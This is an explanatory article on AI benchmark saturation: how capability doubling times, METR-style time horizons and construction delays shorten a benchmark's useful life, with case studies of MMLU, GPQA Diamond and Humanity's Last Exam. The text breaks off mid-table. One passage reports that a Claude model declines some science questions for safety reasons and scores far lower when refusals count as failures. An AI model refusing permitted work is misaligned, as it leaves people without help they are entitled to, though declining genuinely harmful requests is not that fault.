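# Benchmark saturation: how faster AI progress shortens the useful life of benchmarks

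## What benchmark saturation and capability doubling time mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, bugs in real software or pieces of freelance work, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. Benchmark saturation happens when the best models all score so close to the maximum that people can no longer tell from their scores which is better. Saturation now tends to come quickly. The host of the podcast of Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks and tracks AI progress, said that most benchmarks last months and the really good ones last a year or two.

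Benchmarks probably saturate sooner because AI progress is faster. A fixed test covers a limited range of difficulty, and models that improve faster cross that range sooner. One common measure of the speed of progress is the capability doubling time, which is roughly the number of months it takes for the best models to become able to do tasks twice as long. How much a shorter doubling time shortens a benchmark's useful life depends a good deal on how one defines the end of that life.

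### What a benchmark is for

Developers release new models every few months, and most people first want to know whether a new model beats the old ones. Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, expects this demand for comparisons to keep benchmarks in use whatever their flaws.

Benchmark scores are better for comparing models than for measuring absolute ability. If one model scores 80% on a law exam and another scores 65%, that is some reason to prefer the first for legal questions, but it doesn't mean the first model knows 80% of the law or could do 80% of a lawyer's job. *Position* (2025), a paper against testing AI with exams designed for humans, makes a similar distinction. It accepts benchmarks as a reliable way to rank models across a set of related tasks, at least when the models share their training data, but it rejects treating the scores as measurements, partly because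 some models' accuracy changed a lot when researchers rebuilt a test set from scratch.

A benchmark on which every good model scores 94% has lost most of its value, even if the scores are correct.

### Saturation, stagnation and the ceiling

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026), a study of sixty benchmarks, defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approaching the ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not approaching the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation.

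Take an invented test of 1,000 questions on which a perfect model would score 96%. The five best models score 94.6, 94.3, 94.0, 93.7 and 93.4%. Is the first really better than the fifth? A score s on n questions has a standard error of about √(s(1−s)/n), which here comes to 0.75 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a gap has to exceed roughly 2 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 95% level. The gap between first and fifth is 1.2 points. This benchmark has saturated. (Because the models answer the same questions, a question-by-question comparison can pick up somewhat smaller gaps, but the principle stays the same.)

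Now suppose that the five best models score 41.0, 40.4, 39.9, 39.2 and 38.6% on the same test. Chance variation is larger in the middle of the scale, so the gap between first and fifth would have to exceed about 4.3 points to be distinguishable from chance, and it is only 2.4. Again the scores can't be used to rank the models, but they are 55 points below the ceiling, so the benchmark has stagnated rather than saturated.

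The difference between stagnation and saturation matters because stagnation can end. Akhtar and colleagues list several possible causes of stagnation: a limitation that all current models share, noisy scoring, a test too insensitive to register real differences, or quirks in the test itself. A new kind of model may score well above the others and make the benchmark useful again, whereas a saturated benchmark has no room left for such a gain. In practice, stagnation and saturation are hard to tell apart because good estimates of the noise and the ceiling are rare. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so a tight cluster of low scores can look like saturation in their data.

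A benchmark's achievable ceiling is the highest score a perfect model could get under the scoring rule as it stands, errors included. It can be below 100% because the people who write benchmarks make mistakes. If the answer key is wrong on 40 of 1,000 questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 96%. Software benchmarks have a similar problem, because automatic tests decide whether code works, and those tests may be faulty. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected working code. A score well above the ceiling should arouse suspicion, because a model is most likely to match wrong answers if it has seen the answer key.

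Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data. It can raise a model's score without a matching rise in ability, and so cause the benchmark to saturate early.

Saturation doesn't depend on whether models have reached human level, although people often treat a benchmark as finished at that point. If human experts score 70% on the invented test and two models score 78% and 88%, both models have passed the experts, but the test still easily separates the two models. Akhtar and colleagues leave human performance out of their definition of saturation for this reason, and because human scores are often missing or measured inconsistently.

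A good benchmark may saturate simply because models have mastered the task, so saturation doesn't mean that a benchmark has failed. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, thinks that even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release is worth having, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. A saturated benchmark can also still weed out weak models, since a model that scores 60% where the leaders score 94% is clearly behind. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations go wrong, describes such a test as a possible coarse filter that has become unreliable for fine ordering. People need a harder test to pick the best among the leaders.

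### Time horizon and doubling time

Measuring how fast models are improving requires a scale that doesn't stop at 100%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a scale based on how long tasks take people. Most of the researchers work at METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. Their method has three steps.

First, skilled professionals do a set of timed tasks, mainly in software. The length of each task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. The shortest tasks take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. Rewriting parts of a trading program to run much faster on a graphics processor takes 8 hours.

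Next, AI agents attempt the same tasks several times each. An agent is a model that works through many steps, using tools such as a terminal or browser, to finish a task.

Finally, for each agent, the researchers fit a curve for the chance of success against task length:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the length of the task in skilled human working time, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and zero into one half. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the agent has a 50% chance of completing the task, so h is called the agent's 50% time horizon.

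Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than their 50% horizon. A slope β of 0.6 reproduces that ratio. With that slope, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete about 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 80% of 24-minute tasks. In early 2025 the best model in their study, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, up from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019.

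A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on its own; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The task lengths are based on people who are new to each task, like a new hire or a contractor, so someone who already knew the project would often need less time. The figures are for software and related work. METR found similar growth in other fields, but from quite different starting levels.

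The capability doubling time is the calendar time it takes for the best models' time horizon to double. If the horizon is h₀ today and the doubling time is d months, the horizon after m months is h₀ × 2^(m/d). On an ordinary graph, this gives a curve that gets steeper over time. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling takes up the same height, so steady doubling gives a straight line, and a shorter doubling time gives a steeper line.

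Doubling times of seven and four months are realistic to compare because Kwa and colleagues estimated about seven months for 2019 to 2025, while METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the figure since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months. The figures below show how a one-hour horizon grows at each rate. The number of doublings is the height on a logarithmic graph.

| Months elapsed | Horizon if it doubles every 7 months | Horizon if it doubles every 4 months |
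|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour (0 doublings) | 1 hour (0 doublings) |
| 12 | 3.3 hours (1.7) | 8 hours (3) |
| 24 | 10.8 hours (3.4) | 64 hours (6) |
| 28 | 16 hours (4) | 128 hours (7) |

The second line is only 1.75 times as steep as the first, but the gap after 28 months is large. The model on the first line can then complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person two days. The model on the second line can do the same for tasks that take more than three weeks.

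The logarithmic scale also shows why the doubling time is easier to trust than any single horizon. If all the human times are too long by a factor of two, every horizon is too long by the same factor, so the whole line moves up by one step and its slope doesn't change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found roughly this pattern. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that grew with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, but the author lacked the data to test for it.

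Doublings are also not all equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore made a much smaller advance than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both have multiplied their horizon by ten. A constant doubling time describes how the horizon grows on these tasks, but it does not show that the underlying rate of progress is constant.

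### Three ways to date the end

The useful life of a benchmark is the time from its release until it stops separating the best models. The release date is usually easy to find. For the other end there are three candidates:

- (a) the top score reaches about 90% of the achievable ceiling;
- (b) the leading models become statistically indistinguishable;
- (c) major developers stop reporting the benchmark when they release new models.

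End point (a) is the easiest to date because it requires only one score and an estimate of the ceiling. On the invented test, where the ceiling is 96%, it is reached at a score of about 86%, which is 90% of the ceiling. The 90% threshold is a convention and works as an early warning, since the test can still separate a model at 87% from the next at 79%.

End point (b) comes closest to what useful life means, but it is the hardest to determine. Determining it requires several models' scores under the same conditions, with error estimates, and Akhtar and colleagues found that public leaderboards often differ in their set-up and leave out new models. A benchmark that stagnates can also reach (b) before (a), and this can later turn out not to have been the end of its useful life.

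End point (c) depends on what companies decide to publish. For example, *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that developers published no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) or MATH-500 (mathematics problems), two older tests on which strong models had long scored near the top. The paper adds that a missing score does not mean a test is saturated. A developer may also drop a test because it costs too much to run, or because a different one makes its model look better. Developers can also keep reporting a saturated benchmark out of habit, if only so that readers can compare the new model with old ones.

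The three can easily fall many months apart. For example, a benchmark released in January 2024 might reach (a) in March 2025, (b) in September 2025 and (c) in June 2026. Its useful life would be 14, 20 or 29 months, depending on which is used. Dating old benchmarks by (c) and new ones by (a) would make useful lives appear to fall sharply even if they had not changed.

### Leaderboard, agentic and economic tests

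The kind of test people mainly rely on has also changed, and it helps to order benchmarks by three periods, or regimes. In the leaderboard regime, until about 2024, people relied mainly on public rankings based on exam-style questions or users' votes between two answers. In the agentic regime, from about 2024, they turned to tasks that an agent carries out in many steps, such as fixing a bug in a large program. The economic regime began around 2025, with tests built from work that someone would pay for.

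Burnham gives a related account of the models themselves, in which they became able to do most of the easier question-answering tasks around the time of GPT-4. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, later saturated some mathematics benchmarks. Then coding agents started to work well, and tasks that benchmark builders had thought hard became doable. These stages match the regimes only loosely, since the mathematics tests were still mostly questions with known answers and belong with the leaderboards.

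These dates are approximate, and the regimes overlap. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from the end of 2023, belongs to the leaderboard regime. But Burnham considers it properly saturated only from the winter of 2025, when tests for agents were already well established. SWE-Lancer, from early 2025, consists of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs for which clients had paid more than $1 million in total. It fits the agentic and economic regimes equally well.

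## How a doubling time sets the length of a benchmark's useful life

A benchmark's useful life depends on how much the models' time horizon must grow to raise their scores from low to high, and on how many months the horizon takes to double. The calculation below illustrates this with an invented benchmark. Most real benchmarks break at least one of its assumptions.

### From a success curve to a number of months

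Imagine a benchmark whose tasks all take a skilled person one hour. The success curve that Kwa and colleagues fitted gives the expected score of a model with horizon h on tasks of length t. Solving it for the horizon gives

log₂(h/t) = (1/β) × ln(score / (1 − score))

where ln is the natural logarithm. At a score of 10%, the odds of success are 1 to 9 and the logarithm is −2.2. At 90% the odds are 9 to 1 and it is +2.2. The number of doublings between the two scores is therefore

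W = 2 ln 9 / β ≈ 4.4 / β

Task length doesn't affect how many doublings it takes for scores on a benchmark to rise from 10% to 90%. A benchmark of ten-hour tasks takes as many as a benchmark of ten-minute tasks, but the rise starts later.

On METR's tasks, the 80% horizon is one fifth as long as the 50% horizon. This means that β, the slope of the logistic curve, is about 0.6, and that the 50% horizon must double about 7.4 times (W) for the best model's score to rise from 10% to 90%. On the one-hour tasks, the best model scores 10% when its 50% horizon is just under 5 minutes and 90% when it is nearly 13 hours.

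Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes the gap between 50% and 80% success as a delay. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success but only 15 minutes at 80%, a fourfold difference, so models reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about two doublings after they reach 50%.

If developers release the benchmark when the best model scores 10%, and its life ends at 90%, the useful life is

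L = W × d

where d is the doubling time. At seven months per doubling this gives a little over 51 months, and at 3.6 months a little over 26. The figure of 3.6 months comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), whose *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* is METR's update of November 2026. So far, life falls exactly in proportion to the doubling time.

### The months lost to construction

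Benchmarks take time to build, and models improve in the meantime. If the builders fix the difficulty when they start work, and construction takes C months, then

L = W × d − C

With 12 months of construction, the two cases look like this:

| | Horizon doubles every 7 months | Horizon doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Months from 10% to 90% | 51.5 | 26.5 |
| Best model's score on release day | 24% | 45% |
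| Useful life after release, in months | 39.5 | 14.5 |
| Model generations, at one every 3 months | about 13 | about 5 |

The useful life has fallen by 63%, more than the 49% fall in the doubling time, because construction takes 12 months in both cases. During those months, the horizon doubles 1.7 times in the slower case and 3.3 times in the faster one. If it doubled every 1.6 months, the benchmark would be saturated on the day it came out.

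Is a year a realistic time to build a new benchmark? METR released its first set of time-horizon tasks in March 2025 and an enlarged version ten months later, in January 2026. This is only one case, in which METR extended an existing set, and the release dates don't show when the work began. The time needed may also grow as models improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that tasks hard enough to separate the best models need increasingly scarce experts, so each increase in difficulty costs more than the last. They assume this rising cost in their model, though, and spending more may offset some of the added time.

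Builders can also design a benchmark for the models that will exist when it is released. At the faster rate, if they want the best model to score 10% at release, they would have to start with tasks on which today's best model scores 1.5%. That is possible, but when almost no model can solve a task, it is hard to tell whether the task is very difficult or broken.

The number of model generations a benchmark covers depends on what counts as a generation. METR added GPT-5 to its measurements in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 in April 2026, with three versions in between, or about one every two months. It added Claude Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6 about three months apart on average. These are measurement dates, which can lag the releases. Counting only big releases a year apart gives about three generations in the slower case and one in the faster. The difference shrinks if developers release models more often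 when progress is faster. At one doubling per generation, the benchmark covers 5.6 generations in the slower case and 4 in the faster.

### What changes the number of doublings

The figure of 7.4 doublings is quite sensitive to how the benchmark is made. The table varies one factor at a time and holds construction time at 12 months. Useful lives are in months, rounded to the nearest half month.

| Benchmark | Doublings (W) | Life at 7 months per doubling | Life at 3.6 months |
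|---|---|---|---|
| One task length, slope 0.6, start at 10% | 7.4 | 39.5 | 14.5 |
| Tasks spread evenly from 15 minutes to 16 hours | 8.7 | 49 | 19.5 |
| Tasks spread evenly from 1 minute to 17 hours | 10.7 | 62.5 | 26.5 |
| Steeper success curve (slope 1) | 4.4 | 19 | 4 |
| Best model scores 30% when work begins | 5.1 | 23.5 | 6.5 |
| Best model scores 1% when work begins | 11.4 | 67.5 | 29 |

("Evenly" here means on a logarithmic scale.) Useful life falls by more than half in every row. The drop is proportionally largest for the benchmarks with the fewest doublings to spare, because construction uses up a larger share of those doublings.

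A wide spread of task lengths makes a benchmark last longer, but the benchmark then distinguishes less finely between the leading models. A task separates models best when its difficulty is close to what the best ones can do, which is also how Esposito and Zhang model it. On a test with tasks that run from one minute to 17 hours, many of the tasks are too easy or too hard to tell the leaders apart at any given time.

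The steepness of the success curve varies between benchmarks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. Where it had only overall scores, it assumed a slope of roughly 0.6, the average on METR's own tasks. The slope was much higher for competitive programming and lower for questions about videos, where questions about longer videos were hardly more difficult. At a slope of 0.25, W would be almost 18. METR considered the link between success and task length too weak to use below that slope.

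The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons also varies by model. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, about ten times its 80% horizon, which would raise W to 10.5. But METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, found that occasional failures on very easy tasks were flattening the curve. Counting every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success lowered the 50% horizon to 9 hours and nearly doubled the 80% horizon to over 2 hours, which returns W to about 7. The same analysis found that a single slope for all models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a separate slope for each, which is some reason to use one value of W.

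The shape of the curve is harder to check. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, also from 2026, points out that the 20% and 80% horizons aren't fully independent of the 50% horizon, because all three come from one curve with two parameters. The points at 10% and 90% depend even more on that curve being right. The half-life model in Ord's paper is an alternative that assumes an agent has the same chance of going wrong in each minute of a task's length. Success then halves each time the task gets longer by the 50% horizon, and W is only about 4.5. If construction takes a year, the benchmark's useful life would be about 19 months at the slower rate and 4 months at the faster.

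Label errors, by contrast, lower the raw score that marks the end point without changing the number of doublings needed to reach it. With an achievable ceiling of 94%, the end point is a raw score of 84.6%, which is 90% of the ceiling. Ignoring the ceiling and waiting for a raw score of 90% adds another 1.5 doublings, or 11 months at the slower rate, during which the benchmark seems still useful but has little room for improvement. Ceilings of this size are plausible. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted growth curves to record scores and estimated that they were levelling off at 94% on MMLU and 92% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA.

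Guessing also shrinks a benchmark's usable range at the low end. On a test with four options per question, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%, which leaves about 75 points to separate the other models.

### How many tasks it takes to see a difference

A benchmark with room left may still be too small to separate two models. By the same 95% test as before, the smallest visible gap between two models that score around s on n separate tasks is about

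1.96 × √(2s(1 − s)/n)

The last column below shows how many such gaps fit between 10% and 90%, which is roughly how many levels of performance the test can distinguish.

| Number of tasks | Smallest visible gap near 50% | Smallest visible gap near 90% | Distinguishable steps from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.9 points | 8.3 points | 7 |
| 400 | 6.9 points | 4.2 points | 13 |
| 1,600 | 3.5 points | 2.1 points | 27 |

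Halving the smallest score difference that a benchmark can detect takes four times as many tasks. That difference is smaller near 90% than in the middle of the range, but high scores are still harder to compare, because a doubling of the horizon adds only about 5 points at 90%, compared with about 15 in the middle. With 400 tasks, two models need to be roughly half a doubling apart in mid-range, and three quarters of a doubling near the top, for their scores to be distinguishable.

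Models mostly either can or can't do a given task, so ten attempts at one task give much less information than one attempt at each of ten tasks. Nguyen and Fithian expected a model's repeated attempts at a task to agree completely in about 60% of cases if the attempts were independent, but the actual figure was 83%. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the pseudonymous shash42 complained that people were drawing large conclusions about models from only 14 tasks. With one attempt at each of 14 tasks, two models scoring near 50% would have to differ by 37 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

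Faster progress makes successive models easier to tell apart. If a developer releases a model every three months and the horizon doubles every seven months, successive models are about 6 points apart in the middle of the score range. A test of 400 tasks can't reliably separate them, so people would have to compare every second model. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the gap is 12 points and the same test separates them easily, but the benchmark can compare only about five generations of models instead of 13. Faster progress doesn't by itself change the number of levels the test can distinguish between scores of 10% and 90%, but models move through those levels in bigger steps and have passed more of them by the time the benchmark is released.

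### Uneven progress

The doubling time in the formula should be the one for the kind of work the benchmark tests, because doubling times vary a lot between kinds of work. In mid-2025 METR estimated a doubling time of about three months for competition mathematics and about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving system. Assuming the same success curve and no construction time, a benchmark would last about 12 years with a doubling time of 20 months.

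Doubling a task's length may not always increase its difficulty by the same amount. If 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for models, as Nguyen and Fithian's refit suggests, then spreading a benchmark's tasks over that range adds almost nothing to its useful life. There could also be ranges of longer tasks over which difficulty barely rises.

Progress also comes in jumps, since scores only move when someone releases a model. Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at one of METR's public machine-learning tasks, while Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On three others in the same group, the success rate rose from 25% or 50% to at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the new model is simply very good at optimisation problems. A mixed benchmark is less exposed to such jumps, but one made up only of these problems would have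 gone from useful to nearly saturated in one release, whatever the average doubling time.

Past scores only partly support the S-curve. Krakauer compared S-curves with straight lines for the record scores on five benchmarks. An S-curve fitted GPQA Diamond far better and MMLU slightly better. A straight line fitted two mathematics benchmarks better, one clearly and the other marginally. On the fifth, a programming test, the best fit was an S-curve that levelled off at an impossible 104%. Seven to ten data points per benchmark are too few to settle which shape is right, but a formula that assumes an S-curve for every benchmark will probably be wrong for some.

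### Ability has no natural unit

A more basic objection is that "general capability" has no good scale. To say that capability is growing faster, one needs a scale on which equal distances mean equal improvements. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness lacks this property. It correctly ranks topaz at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10, but the step from corundum to diamond is far larger than the step from topaz to corundum. Benchmark scores have the same problem. Going from 40% to 50% might take a much smaller improvement in ability than going from 90% to 95%, or a much larger one, and the scores alone don't show which.

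Time horizons have the apparent advantage of a real unit, minutes of human work, but the time people need may grow exponentially as problems get harder. In that case, steady improvement in a model's underlying ability would show up as a horizon that keeps doubling. Treating the horizon itself as capability would also imply, strangely, that every doubling adds as much capability as all previous progress in AI put together. Statistical scales based on right and wrong answers don't solve the problem, because their units describe the odds of answering test questions correctly and their spacing depends on the curve the statistician assumed.

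It isn't clear that AI capability is a single quantity. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that one common factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024. The later group contained just four models, so the drop could be noise. If the drop is real, models are becoming more specialised, and a single doubling time will predict their scores on any one benchmark less well.

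The choice of tests can also make progress look faster than it is. If a task has 20 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task 36% of the time, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it 67% of the time. If newer benchmarks contain more tasks like this, their scores will rise faster and they will saturate sooner, even if models improve at the same pace as before. Horizons estimated from such tasks would also double faster.

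The life formula mostly doesn't depend on how capability is defined, because it multiplies the number of doublings by the months per doubling, so the unit cancels and the answer is in months. Defining capability as the logarithm of the horizon, or as its square, changes how the speed of progress is described, but the best model still passes 10% and 90% on the same dates. The ranking of models on a given test also stays the same. The formula does need horizon growth to predict scores on the benchmark in question, but researchers can check this for each benchmark without a general scale of ability.

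## Exam questions and public leaderboards: MMLU, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and Arena

The leaderboard regime relied mainly on exam questions with known answers. These are easy to mark, but researchers kept having to write harder ones. Public leaderboards developed alongside the exams. Some averaged exam scores, and one, now called Arena, was based on users' votes.

### MMLU and MMLU-Pro

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, September 2020) introduced the MMLU benchmark. Students collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions from practice exams and other free material online. The questions have four options each and cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%. The best model in the paper, a smaller one called UnifiedQA that specialised in answering questions, scored 48.9%.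 The researchers estimated that experts would score about 90% in their own fields.

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, which left little room for improvement. By July 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had both scored 88.7%, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had scored 88.6%. MMLU's test set has about 14,000 questions, enough to detect differences of roughly 0.7 points, so the near-tie wasn't due to a shortage of questions. In September 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 92.3%, and o3 reached 93.3% in spring 2025.

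MMLU-Pro, which Wang, Ma and colleagues released in June 2024, has about 12,000 questions in 14 subject areas. They dropped the easiest MMLU questions, added ones that need more reasoning, and raised the number of options from four to ten, so that guessing scores only about 10%. GPT-4o still got 72.6%, which is high for a new benchmark. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) cites a rule of thumb from Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, that the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark, and that a benchmark that starts at 80% is already dead.

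If scores followed the success curve for METR's tasks, a rise from 72.6% to 90% would take two doublings of the time horizon, or 7 to 14 months at the two speeds compared earlier. The actual rise took about 17 months, from GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The rough agreement may be partly luck, since the curve comes mostly from software tasks. By August 2026, the best score reported in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* was 91.6%, from Claude Opus 5.

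### GPQA Diamond

GPQA, from November 2023, consists of questions in biology, physics and chemistry that people can't easily answer by searching the web. Rein, Hou and colleagues had a specialist write each question, two other specialists in the same field answer it, and three skilled people from other fields try it with full web access. The specialists got 65% right. The non-specialists got 34% right, although they spent more than half an hour on a typical question.

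Most people report results only on the Diamond subset, the 198 questions that the specialists answered correctly and that at most one of the three non-specialists did. This selection raises the specialists' score because it removes many of the questions they got wrong. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page from a company that tests models independently, gives the specialists' score on Diamond as 65%, whereas LabIndex gives 81.3% for Diamond and 65% for GPQA as a whole. A claim that a model has "beaten the experts" on GPQA Diamond could therefore mean that it scored above 65% or above 81.3%.

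When GPQA was released, GPT-4 scored about 39% on its Diamond questions. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 96.3% in tests run by Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI credits GPQA with "remarkable staying power" in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) but now considers it clearly saturated.

On 1 September 2026, the *GPQA Diamond* page of Vals AI, another independent tester, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45%, GPT-5.6 Sol second with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 third with 94.70%. The gap between first and third is one and a half questions. Half a question is possible because Vals AI uses two kinds of prompt. The simple 95% test for independent scores doesn't distinguish the leader from any of the next 23 models, the lowest of which scored 90.91%.

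With so few questions, details of the scoring rule can affect a model's score more than its ability does. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declines some science questions for safety reasons, and Vals AI let an older Claude model answer those. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scores 93.18% under that arrangement and 55.56% if refusals count as failures.

### Humanity's Last Exam

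By 2024 it was getting hard to find questions with short, checkable answers that the best models got wrong. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, and the data company Scale AI decided to pay for them. According to Scale AI, nearly 1,000 contributors from over 500 institutions competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors first had to test a question on leading models, and it went to expert reviewers only if the models failed. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts reached the reviewers.

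Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) released *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025 with about 3,000 questions. They cut it to 2,500 that April, after paying people to find errors and removing questions that a web search could answer. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and 14% need a picture. The rest have short answers, which a language model usually marks against an answer key.

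OpenAI's o1 had the best score when Humanity's Last Exam launched, 8.3%, which satisfies Press's rule. Weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported 26.6% for OpenAI's deep research, an agent that gathers information for several minutes before answering. The exam's makers had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Their forecast was only slightly early, since Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* put the record in mid-February 2026 at 48.4%, from Gemini 3 Deep Think.

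Scores on Humanity's Last Exam are easy to confuse, because some testers allow tools such as web search and others don't, and some leave out the questions with pictures. Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* cites this confusion as a reason it was created. Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam* page lists the top model as "still under 35%" in one place and at 54.0% in another. A third-party summary of Anthropic's results, *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives Claude Mythos Preview 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. Web access also lets models look up the answers. Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss the exam, had another model read the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if the tested model had found it in such a source.

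The latest scores come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's autumn 2026 launch page for that model. With tools, three Anthropic models score 65.0%, 63.8% and 63.6%, and GPT-6 Astra scores 57.2%. In this range, the exam can only distinguish models whose scores differ by at least about 2.7 points, so it separates GPT-6 Astra from the Anthropic models but can't rank those three. GPT-6 Astra leads the same table on GPQA Diamond, so the two exams rank different models first.

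### How wrong answer keys lower the ceiling

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had experts recheck 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject. They estimated that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error. Some questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, some have no correct option or more than one, and some are too unclear to answer. Errors are more common in some subjects than in others, and they affect 57% of the virology questions.

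A perfect model that lost the point on every faulty question would score 93.5%. It would probably do slightly better, because a good guess can still match the answer key on an unclear question. The best published score is 93.3%, just below that figure. The curve that Krakauer fitted to earlier record scores levelled off at 94%, so two quite different methods give nearly the same ceiling.

Estimates of the maximum score agree less well for GPQA Diamond. According to LabIndex, Epoch AI estimates about 95%, because 5 to 10% of the questions may be invalid. Krakauer's curve gave 92%, which 17 models on Vals AI's list have since passed. GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% is above Epoch AI's figure by only two or three questions. A model that guesses on a broken four-option question will sometimes match the answer key, so this small excess is weak evidence that the model had seen the answers.

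Humanity's Last Exam was especially prone to wrong answer keys because it filtered out questions that existing models answered correctly. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and that the models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly but never match a wrong key. Out of 100 submissions, 19 sound questions and all 5 faulty ones pass the filter, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. Expert reviewers then have to find the faulty ones among questions so specialised that few people can check the answers.

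FutureHouse, a research non-profit that builds AI for science, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that need no picture. Skarlinski, Laurent and colleagues (2025) used human experts and an agent that searches the scientific literature, and found that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key gives oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of this element, which last about a thousandth of a second or less, and it would probably be a solid rather than a gas. The auditors also noted that the exam's reviewers didn't have to check an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

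The exam's makers partly confirmed the finding in their own check. Their experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, and about 15% across the whole exam. According to Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the makers hoped to keep revising the questions and later launched HLE-Rolling, a version with regular corrections and new questions. Corrections raise the highest score a model can get by answering correctly, but scores from before and after a correction are no longer strictly comparable.

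If 15% of the answer keys are wrong, the ceiling is around 85%, and the best model is 20 points below it. If FutureHouse's higher error rate applied to every subject, the ceiling would be near 70% and the exam would be nearly saturated. The lower rate seems more plausible for the exam as a whole, since mathematics is its largest subject and mathematical answers are easier to check. However, the best score with tools barely rose between spring and autumn 2026, from 64.7% with Claude Mythos Preview to 65.0% with Claude Fable 5.1. Progress may have stalled temporarily, or the ceiling may be well below 85%.

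### Dating the end of each exam

The table gives the three end points for each exam, with months since release in brackets.

| Benchmark | Released | First top score | Latest top score | (a) 90% of the ceiling | (b) Leaders tied | (c) Developers stop reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Sept 2020 | 48.9% | 93.3% (o3, 2025) | March 2023 (30) | July 2024 (46) | April 2025 to Aug 2026 (55–71) |
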